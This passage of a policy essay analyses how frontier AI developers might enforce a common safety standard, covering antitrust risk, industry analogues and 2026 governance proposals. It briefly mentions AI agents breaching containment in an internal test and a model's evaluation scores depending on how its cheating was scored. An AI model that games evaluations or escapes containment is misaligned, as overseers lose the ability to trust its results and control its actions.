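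Safety is not a complete defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Developers could still argue that a standard improves competition, for example by helping customers compare how safe products are.

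### What procedure and independence change

These cases suggest that fair procedure isn't enough to make a penalty lawful, and isn't always necessary. The dress designers lost even though they had tribunals and appeals, while the Court did not condemn the cooperative for giving no hearing. Procedure helps mainly as evidence, because notice, a hearing and published reasons let a court see whether a penalty addressed a real danger and went no further than necessary. An independent panel helps to answer the complaint against the steel makers, who used their own votes to keep a competing product out. But a few companies that build the most capable models may well have market power, so a penalty that denied X something it needed to compete would be risky however independent the panel was.

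Section 1 applies to agreements, so the rivals would be safer if each decided alone how to respond to a published ruling, as Hadfield and Weingast's buyers do. However, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Court inferred an agreement among film distributors who had all followed a proposed plan, knowing that the others had received the same invitation. A ruling that publicly called on A, B, C and D to penalise X might support the same inference, because the common knowledge that helps them coordinate could also be used as evidence against them.

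The legal risk depends on the penalty. If an independent body publishes a finding or withdraws a certificate, customers can still buy from X. A deposit does not stop anyone from trading with X either, although the dress designers' fines on their own members did not make their scheme legal. A joint withdrawal of model access looks like a boycott. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint delay is also risky, because courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output. It adds that existing statutes for joint research offer only partial protection.

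Even a modest legal risk could stop a rival from taking part. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case can usually collect three times its loss, so X could collect $45 million for its $15 million loss. In the earlier example, a patient rival spent $2 million on a penalty for protection worth $4.5 million, a net gain of $2.5 million. If three rivals shared the damages equally, each should stay out if it saw more than about a 17 per cent chance of losing in court. X could also collect the whole sum from one rival, and a rival that expected to pay it all should stay out if the chance was above about 6 per cent. Both figures ignore legal fees.

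### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A restrictive agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than is indispensable, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies must prove all four conditions. If they fail, the European Commission can fine each of them up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

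Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard is normally harmless if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, companies can use it on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A standard backed by coordinated penalties would not meet the last condition. It would not automatically be illegal, but the developers would have to justify it in more detail.

A 2021 case suggests that an agreement to delay new models could breach EU competition law. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had based a cartel finding only on limits to technical development. The carmakers had held back a technology that reduced harm, so AI developers would have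 a better justification for delay, but the developers would still have to prove it.

European law also limits how final a private ruling can be. The International Skating Union threatened skaters with penalties up to a lifetime ban for entering events it had not authorised. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that powers to authorise events and penalise skaters need clear, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. It also objected to making skaters take their disputes to arbitration in Switzerland without effective review under EU competition law. A panel's ruling on X could therefore be final under the common standard, but X would need access to a court that could check whether the ruling and the penalty complied with Article 101.

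### Do developers need an exemption?

US companies have had no general guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, withdrew their guidelines from 2000. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked the agencies to include safe harbours, which are defined kinds of cooperation they would not challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that the comment period closed in May and that the agencies had issued no replacement by July.

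The developers disagree about how much protection from antitrust law they need. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also thought the company could address safety without waiting for an exemption, the Associated Press reported. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

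FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He was considering updating guidance that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and he offered to meet any frontier developer. None had asked for a meeting as of mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, thought existing law was sufficient.

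Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains why the 2014 cybersecurity guidance may not cover every kind of cooperation on AI safety. The guidance covers technical warnings about threats, which resemble reports of a model's weaknesses or misuse. Agreements about release dates or the pace of development are much closer to the decisions that competitors must make separately. Joint penalties seem even further from what the guidance covers, since they are meant to make a competitor worse off. Agency guidance also cannot stop private lawsuits, although courts may find it persuasive.

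Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, including agency opinions on specific plans. Such opinions often take months, which Just Security calls too slow when cooperation is urgent. The delay is less of a problem for a standing system of rulings, because developers could submit the standard, the panel's procedures and the list of penalties before any case arose.

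On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a narrow exemption from competition law. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate version, companies could share information and coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" to address defined AI security risks if they notified the Justice Department in writing. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) said the Attorney General could seek an injunction against anyone who abused the exemption, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) said the bans on price-fixing and monopolisation would remain.

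Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, and at one point succeeded (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A similar House proposal (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*) would protect companies that exchange information for the "exclusive purpose" of coordinating strategies to reduce security risks. That wording might cover a joint pause while X repaired its test environment, but it would be a weaker defence for companies that suspended unrelated projects with X to punish a breach that had already ended.

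### Would safety rules protect incumbents?

Ferguson's suspicion rests on an old argument that established companies can use regulation to keep out new competitors. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. An antitrust exemption would then let the established companies coordinate while compliance costs kept new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request for an exemption as "a ruse".

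AI Central makes a similar argument about the accord that six companies signed with the White House in September. Every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight of the kind the accord describes, while smaller companies would have to build them. If Congress later turned the accord into law, the signatories would already comply. They do have these incentives, but that does not show that the rules are unnecessary. An agent built by a newcomer can break into a hospital's computers as easily as one built by Google, and a company may support a rule because the rule is both profitable and sensible.

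A standard can reduce the burden on smaller companies. Its duties could depend on a model's capabilities, so that a company with weaker models would have very few. Members could pay deposits and fund shared evaluators in proportion to their revenue. Small developers and customers could help write the rules. If the rules also forced the largest companies to change their own conduct, there would be less reason to suspect that they existed only to exclude others.

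Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would remain a hard case. A developer cannot recall one after release, which is a serious reason for caution. But companies that sell access to closed models would gain customers if a standard restricted open ones, so they should not decide whether a particular release was a breach.

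## What do other systems of shared rulings and penalties show?

Frontier developers have no record of penalising each other under a common standard, but other industries, sports bodies and governments have run comparable systems for decades. The table compares six of them.

| System | Who rules | Is the ruling final? | Who imposes the penalty | What happened when members disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
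| Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme, in its first decade | Nobody, since each company assessed itself | There was no ruling | Nobody in practice | Slow companies stayed in the programme |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects US reactors for their owners | Teams of INPO staff and visitors from other plants | No, because the federal regulator makes its own judgement | Other chief executives, the insurer and, in the worst cases, the regulator | One owner changed little until the regulator closed its plant |
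| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerages | A hearing panel, then an internal appeal council | No, because a federal agency and the courts can review it | FINRA | A brokerage sued over whether FINRA could expel it before a federal review |
| Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, which decide when a form of debt insurance pays out | Banks and funds by an 80 per cent vote, or else three outsiders | Yes, under the contracts | The contracts oblige sellers to pay | Outsiders overruled a majority of seven to four |
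| World Anti-Doping Code | Sports bodies, then the Court of Arbitration for Sport | Nearly | Sports federations and event organisers | Sports treated Russia differently in 2016 and alike after a ruling in 2020 |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | A panel, then an Appellate Body until 2019 | Until 2019, and since then only among members that agree to it | The government that won the case | Losing governments appealed to a body with no judges |

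### Responsible Care: a standard without rulings

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

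The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but they set no level of pollution that would count as a breach. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One board member called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by 2000, when King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined whether the programme had worked.

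King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that US factories must file with the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of the same size, in the same industry and year, so that a company would not look clean merely because its products could be made with little pollution.

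Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, they again found slower improvement during membership, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

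The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. That fall alone does not show that Responsible Care succeeded, because non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier and left them with fewer easy improvements.

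King and Lenox thought that membership could act as a "smoke screen". A careless company gained the programme's good name, and after an accident it could argue that it had followed accepted practice. They also noticed that the members shared a reputation. Pollution harmed a member only if the public found out and blamed the industry, so the association could protect its members by improving public opinion without reducing emissions.

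Two later studies fit that explanation. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participants' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers estimated that taking part reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. An explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the company, whereas few people notice routine emissions. AI developers with a similar programme might likewise work hard to prevent another Hugging Face breach and do much less about harms that build up slowly.

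The association later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King's list of what effective programmes have in common includes impartial checks on compliance and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

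### Nuclear power: private ratings and a regulator behind them

The owners of US reactors founded INPO in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they faced the risk that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, but they built a much stronger system. The owners oversaw INPO while giving it the authority to press individual owners to change, an unusual arrangement noted in an early description published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

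INPO sends teams to each plant that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. If a team finds large enough gaps, INPO writes up an "area for improvement", according to Jeff Place of INPO in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not the public. The executives have good reason to press a colleague whose plant is rated poorly, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute to the compensation if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

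A poor rating can also raise an owner's insurance premiums. One mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures, covers essentially all US nuclear utility property, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Devanney's blog post *Why is INPO far more effective*, which is scathing about the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A careless owner therefore cannot switch to a cheaper insurer, whereas an AI developer could change insurers or go uninsured.

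At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure through INPO's private ratings was not enough to change the owner's behaviour until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was part of the problem, and the company's chairman and president left within months.

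King and Lenox reported that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* explains that the NRC runs its own inspections and sorts reactors into five performance categories, and that a reactor in the fifth must shut down. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reported that the NRC put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second category for 2025.

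Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. US reactors also became more reliable, running at about 90 per cent of capacity by the early 2000s, up from less than 60 per cent in 1980. But the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, equipment improved and many plants changed hands, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Plant owners also had less reason than AI developers to keep secrets from each other, because most were regional monopolies when they founded INPO and did not lose customers by sharing their methods.

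### FINRA: rulings with three levels of review

More than 3,000 US brokerages compete for customers. Federal law requires almost any brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a ruling cannot simply leave.

When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm, a panel hears the case. A professional hearing officer chairs the panel, which usually also includes two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council that includes people from inside and outside the industry, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty that it finds excessive, but it cannot increase one on the firm's appeal.

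Most penalties take effect only after review, which takes time. Expulsion is harder to delay if a firm is endangering its customers, but it is also more difficult to reverse if FINRA was wrong. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a brokerage challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through a fast procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered FINRA not to carry out the expulsion before the SEC had a chance to review it. The judges reasoned that expulsion would probably put the firm out of business before that review, so a private body would in practice make the final decision. A private panel empowered by federal law to shut a US developer out of its market might face the same objection.

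FINRA publishes the disciplinary history of individual brokers, so every firm can see whom it has punished. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru used these records to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints and findings by regulators. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those found to have committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year.

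Those figures matter for coordinated penalties because many firms hired offenders even though their misconduct was public. Some firms may have judged that an adviser deserved another chance, while others seem to have tolerated misconduct generally. FINRA can impose its own fines and bans whatever employers do, but the extra penalty that depended on separate employers was applied inconsistently. The study cannot show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, since there is no comparable group of US brokers outside its oversight.

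### Credit derivatives: competitors vote and outsiders break the deadlock

The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees are the closest example of rivals judging a case together. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The seller must pay the buyer if the company suffers a "credit event" such as bankruptcy or certain kinds of restructuring. Until 2009, each buyer and seller had to decide between themselves whether a credit event had happened. A bank that had bought protection from one firm and sold it to another could face different answers on the two contracts, and a dispute over one contract could delay many others.

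Today a committee of dealers and investment funds gives one answer for every credit derivatives contract on standard terms. An answer needs at least 80 per cent of the votes; otherwise, three outside reviewers decide. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, commissioned an independent review, *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). Everyone consulted for it wanted some process that produced a single binding answer. The committees had handled 142 questions in five years and answered about 57 per cent of them within 30 days.

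In 2025, the committee had to decide whether the restructuring of Ardagh Packaging, part of an Irish packaging group, had become a credit event by 7 October. Under the standard contract, a restructuring becomes a credit event once the company has agreed it with enough holders "to bind all holders". Large majorities of Ardagh's noteholders had signed a binding agreement to swap their notes for new debt or for shares, but the company had not yet carried out the swap.

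The EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records that four members voted yes and seven voted no on 20 October. Settling the question required nine of the eleven to agree, so it went to outside review. EMEA Determinations Committee minutes from November show that the members voted seven to four to take it back, which the rules allow if new information appears. The question then returned to the reviewers with three later dates added.

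The two sides agreed on the facts, so their dispute was almost entirely about what the words meant. In the External Review Panel of the Determinations Committee's *Decision* (2025), three senior English barristers unanimously chose yes. The side arguing for no had said that some outstanding conditions, but not mere formalities, stopped the agreement from binding everyone. The reviewers objected that this side had worded its test in six different ways and that the committee did not know which conditions remained. They preferred a clearer rule under which the agreement counts once enough holders have committed themselves, whatever conditions remain for carrying it out. They accepted that sellers might one day have to pay for a restructuring that never went ahead. Earlier committee decisions did not help them, because too little information had been published about each to rely on.

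The ruling affected more than $3.5 billion of contracts, according to *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* by Arnold (2025), whose law firm had argued for yes. Under a simple majority, the answer would have been no. The rules treat the committee as having ratified the reviewers' decision as soon as it is published, so the losing side did not have to be persuaded. In January 2026 the committee rejected a challenge from Arini, a fund that had sold protection on Ardagh, over which notes would help set the payout, according to Bloomberg's *CDS Panel Quashes Challenge From Arini Over Ardagh’s Auction* (2026). In February the committee voted nine to one for the terms of the auction that would set the size of the payout, and the nine included five of the seven members that had earlier voted no, according to the EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations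 Committee Decision* (2026).

Rivals can evidently stay in a system after losing an expensive argument, but these rivals had little choice, because the ruling changed what existing contracts required. Nobody had to decide afterwards whether to join a penalty. AI developers could do the same by writing the common standard into their joint-project contracts, so that a ruling against one developer would automatically suspend its joint projects. Competition law would still apply to such an agreement.

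The way the committees choose reviewers also prevents deadlock. Under the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020), members can choose reviewers unanimously from an approved list. If they can't agree, a secretary draws names at random from those whom a supermajority has not excluded. Reviewers must pick one of the competing answers without altering it and explain their choice. If they don't decide in time, a new panel takes over.

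Conflicts of interest are a more serious weakness. Members may hold contracts whose value depends on how they vote, and critics have long accused them of voting for their own positions. An older NZ Herald report found that the rules did not allow members to step aside and that removing everyone with a conflict might leave nobody to vote. The 2024 review found no general feeling that the committees reached wrong answers, although nine of those it consulted were members. It still identified conflicts as the greatest risk to the system. Members also hesitated to dissent because others had accused past dissenters of self-interest.

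The same review noted that several dealers had left. It could not pinpoint why firms had become less willing to serve, but the workload, the difficulty of managing conflicts and the fear of lawsuits all seemed to play a part. Only three of the five seats for funds were filled. The review favoured adding independent members. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) reports that the committees voted in July 2025 to create a separate governance body that can change the rules but has no part in rulings.

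### Anti-doping: one code and many enforcers

In sport, dozens of organisations enforce one standard, the World Anti-Doping Code. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments run together, writes the code. National agencies and sports federations test athletes and bring cases, and they must honour each other's bans. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne hears the last appeal on the merits, and a Swiss court can overturn its decisions only on narrow grounds.

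In July 2016 an investigator working for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that Russian officials had run a scheme to hide positive tests. WADA could recommend a response but had no power to keep Russia out of the Olympics that August. The athletics federation excluded almost all Russian track and field athletes, and the weightlifting federation excluded the whole Russian team. The International Olympic Committee left the decision to each sport, and about 270 Russians competed. The International Paralympic Committee then barred the entire Russian team from its own games. These organizations had much the same evidence but disagreed about whether to punish athletes without individual proof of guilt.

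Two years later, the IOC and CAS disagreed about individual athletes. The IOC had disqualified 43 Russians for doping at the 2014 Winter Olympics. On 1 February 2018 CAS cleared 28 of them for lack of evidence, but the IOC refused to invite those who still wanted to compete at the games opening the following week. They appealed again and lost. CAS accepted that not inviting somebody was a decision about eligibility, not a penalty. Developer A could make the same argument if it suspended a project with X after a ruling had cleared X.

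From April 2018, new rules closed part of this gap by letting WADA propose penalties for a national agency that broke the Code. If the agency objected, CAS would decide, and its ruling would bind every organisation that had signed the Code. In December 2019, WADA used the rules to propose four years of penalties after finding that somebody had manipulated data from a Moscow laboratory before investigators received it. A year later, CAS agreed that the manipulation had happened but cut the penalties to two years and let Russians compete as neutrals if they were not serving bans of their own.

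WADA said it was disappointed with the shorter period, and many athletes thought the ruling far too weak. The organisers of the next summer and winter Olympics still applied the same terms, which had not happened in 2016. A final tribunal can therefore get many enforcers to apply the same ruling even when some of them dislike it. It is unclear whether the ruling reduced doping, because the figures leave out athletes who cheat without being caught.

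Members can still put pressure on the system from outside. The US government withheld $3.6 million that it owed WADA for 2024, after a dispute over WADA's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. CAS decisions have also become less final in Europe. In August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the Belgian football club RFC Seraing, that national courts must be able to check CAS decisions against the basic principles of EU law.

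### World trade: what happens when the final authority stops working

The WTO no longer has the final authority it once had over trade disputes. The rules its members agreed in the 1990s provide for a panel to hear each dispute and an Appellate Body to hear any appeal. Members then adopt the report unless all of them, including the winner, object, so the loser cannot block it alone. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise tariffs against it. The other members do not join in, so the penalty is not coordinated even though the ruling is shared.

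*Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System* describes how the United States, once one of this system's strongest supporters, came to criticise the Appellate Body's approach to judging. The United States blocked new appointments, which needed every member's consent. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear a case.

Panels continued to rule, but a losing government could now appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the panel's report could not take effect until the appeal was over. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it the following month after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Governments started 39 disputes in 2018 but about ten or fewer a year from 2020 to 2024. A government has less reason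 to bring a case if the loser can block the result, though other tensions in world trade probably contributed to the fall.

Some governments went back to acting on their own. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate if it won before a World Trade Organization panel and the other side appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. The EU would still rely on the panel's ruling, but it would decide for itself when it had waited long enough to retaliate.

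In 2020 a group of other WTO members rebuilt a final appeal stage among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), using an existing WTO rule about arbitration (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025, *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). They promised in advance to let arbitrators hear any appeals between them and to accept the result. Around 60 WTO members, counting the EU's member states, now take part, according to IDOS's *After Yaoundé*. In July 2025 MPIA arbitrators reversed parts of a panel report and sided with the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries.

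The MPIA binds only the members that joined it, and the United States has not. Kanth (2026) reported in *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* that the United States had blocked appointments to the Appellate Body 97 times by 22 May 2026. A month earlier, according to Third World Network, US officials doubted that even a reformed system would be viable and hinted that they would rather settle disputes one to one. Seun, in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, called reform of the dispute system a "footnote" at the WTO's ministerial conference in March. *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025) predicts that the Appellate Body will remain out of action for years and expresses hope that the MPIA will eventually serve every member.

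Willing members can therefore keep a final authority after a powerful member withdraws its support, but they can't bind that member. AI developers could at least avoid giving each member a veto over appointments, for example by using the random draw from credit derivatives, which would have kept the Appellate Body staffed.

### How AI developers differ

The number of firms affects almost every part of these designs. In the Ardagh case, three of the eleven members could send the question to outsiders. If X's four rivals used the same 80 per cent rule, any one of them could do so, since three votes out of four is only 75 per cent. Outsiders would then decide most disputed cases, which might be an advantage, given the rivals' conflicts of interest. Losing one member would also do more damage in so small a group. Sixty WTO members can keep trading under their own arrangement without the United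 States, but a penalty against X needs the support of three of its four rivals.

AI also changes faster than most of these standards. The committee judging Ardagh applied definitions from 2014, and major revisions of WADA's Code have usually come about six years apart. Anthropic changed its safety policy five times between February and July 2026. The outside review of Ardagh ended eight weeks after the committee's first vote, which is quick by legal standards, but CAS took a year to rule on WADA's proposed penalties for Russia. After a year, the model involved in a breach might no longer be in use, and a ruling might give little guidance on its successor.

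Measurement causes disputes even in older fields. King and Lenox's toxicity weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a newer set that a federal agency was developing. But the researchers could still count the pounds of each chemical a factory released, and an anti-doping laboratory can test a second sample from the same athlete. METR's three estimates for one AI model ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. Developers could expect more arguments about whether a threshold had been crossed, and fewer cases like Ardagh, in which both sides began with agreed facts.

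Rulings on AI safety differ most from rulings on credit derivatives in whom a mistake can harm. If the reviewers were wrong about Ardagh, the sellers of protection lost money and the buyers gained it, and both had agreed to the rules. A wrong ruling that cleared a careless AI developer could harm people who never accepted the standard and have no representative on the panel. Chemical plants and reactors also endanger outsiders, but federal agencies can inspect both, so the industry's own programme is not the public's only protection. King and Lenox suspected that an industry programme might need penalties from "informed outsiders", independent enough to be unbiased and close enough to see what each company does. They warned that such people would often struggle to get the information, even though companies in the industry they were writing about had to report their emissions by law.

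## Who would have the last word under the proposals for frontier AI?

During 2026, AI executives, governments and legislatures proposed or set up half a dozen ways to oversee frontier developers. Nearly all of them assign someone to check a developer's safety work, but few specify who decides whether the developer broke the rules if it disputes the result.

### A federal agency or an industry body

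In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked the US government to treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft. An outside tester would check every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then stop or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

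In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, with the industry paying for most of the work under federal supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned their own version, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The table shows who would do each of the five enforcement jobs under the three designs.

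| Job | Amodei's federal agency | Hassabis's standards body | The companies' planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | The government, for four named risks | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The authority |
| Establish the facts | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Probably auditors that the authority certifies |
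| Rule on the case | The government, after the outside test | The body, by passing or failing a model | Not set out |
| Impose the penalty | The government blocks or reverses a release | Once testing is compulsory, a failed model stays off the US market | Not set out |
| Hear appeals | Probably the federal courts | Not named, though FINRA's rulings can go to a federal agency and then the courts | Not set out |

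Under Amodei's plan, the government has the last word on a release, subject to the courts. US companies can normally challenge a federal agency's decision before a judge, who checks whether the agency followed the law and reasoned sensibly but does not repeat the tests. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to the four risks and protected against political favouritism, and a court could enforce both limits.

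Amodei's plan also leaves room for a second ruling on the same events. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that a company should answer for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Courts would then decide what "reasonable" means, the question that divided developer X's rivals, but only after someone had suffered harm and sued. The agency might clear X's model for release while a jury found that X had been careless in containing its agents. Both decisions could be correct, since they concern different questions, but rivals who had agreed to act on "the ruling" would need to know which one counted.

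Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, in which developers share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

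Hassabis would update the tests about once a quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Secrecy would also make the tests harder to contest, because a developer that failed could not argue that the questions were unfair unless the body revealed them and spoiled the test. An appeal panel that examined the questions in confidence could solve this problem, but his proposal does not mention one. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not specify who would decide that.

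Both designs focus on model releases, so they would have done little about the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. Hassabis would encourage developers to adopt good practices such as strong internal security, but his pass mark applies to the model. Amodei's agency would at least receive a prompt report of the incident. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) widened his proposal to five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. At least two of these would cover what developers do before a release.

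OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards for frontier AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. An international standard would do only the first of the five jobs. If a certificate depended on it, some body would have to grant and withdraw the certificate, and governments would have to honour that body's decisions, as sports federations honour each other's doping bans. Otherwise, each country where the developer wanted to sell would settle a dispute separately.

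### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint project on 15 September. Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified them. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then decided to go ahead without it, aiming to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

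The authority's standards would cover how developers test a model before releasing it, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors become certified. The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan found that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. It is also unclear whether a member could release a model that failed a test, who would choose the auditor in a particular case, and whether a member could resign after a ruling against it.

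The last of those could decide whether the rulings matter. Federal law keeps brokerages in FINRA, but no such law would bind a developer to the companies' own authority. As with the law merchant's judge, X would therefore reject any penalty greater than the value of its membership. A contract could hold X for longer. If each founder agreed in advance to accept the authority's rulings for, say, five years, binding arbitration or an ordinary court could settle a dispute over a ruling.

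Three founders are also too few for the penalty in the running example, which needs three rivals to act. In a body with three members, X has only two rivals, so even if both joined the penalty, X would keep $2 million of its saving. The founders would have to admit more members, require deposits, or find a penalty that customers impose.

Certifying auditors may turn out to be the authority's most important function. If large customers, insurers or state officials came to require a report from a certified auditor, developers that had never joined the authority would need one too. ASME's boiler code gained much of its force in a similar way, from the states that adopted it. The authority could then influence these developers, and they would have good reason to ask who ran it.

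### Evaluators inside the companies

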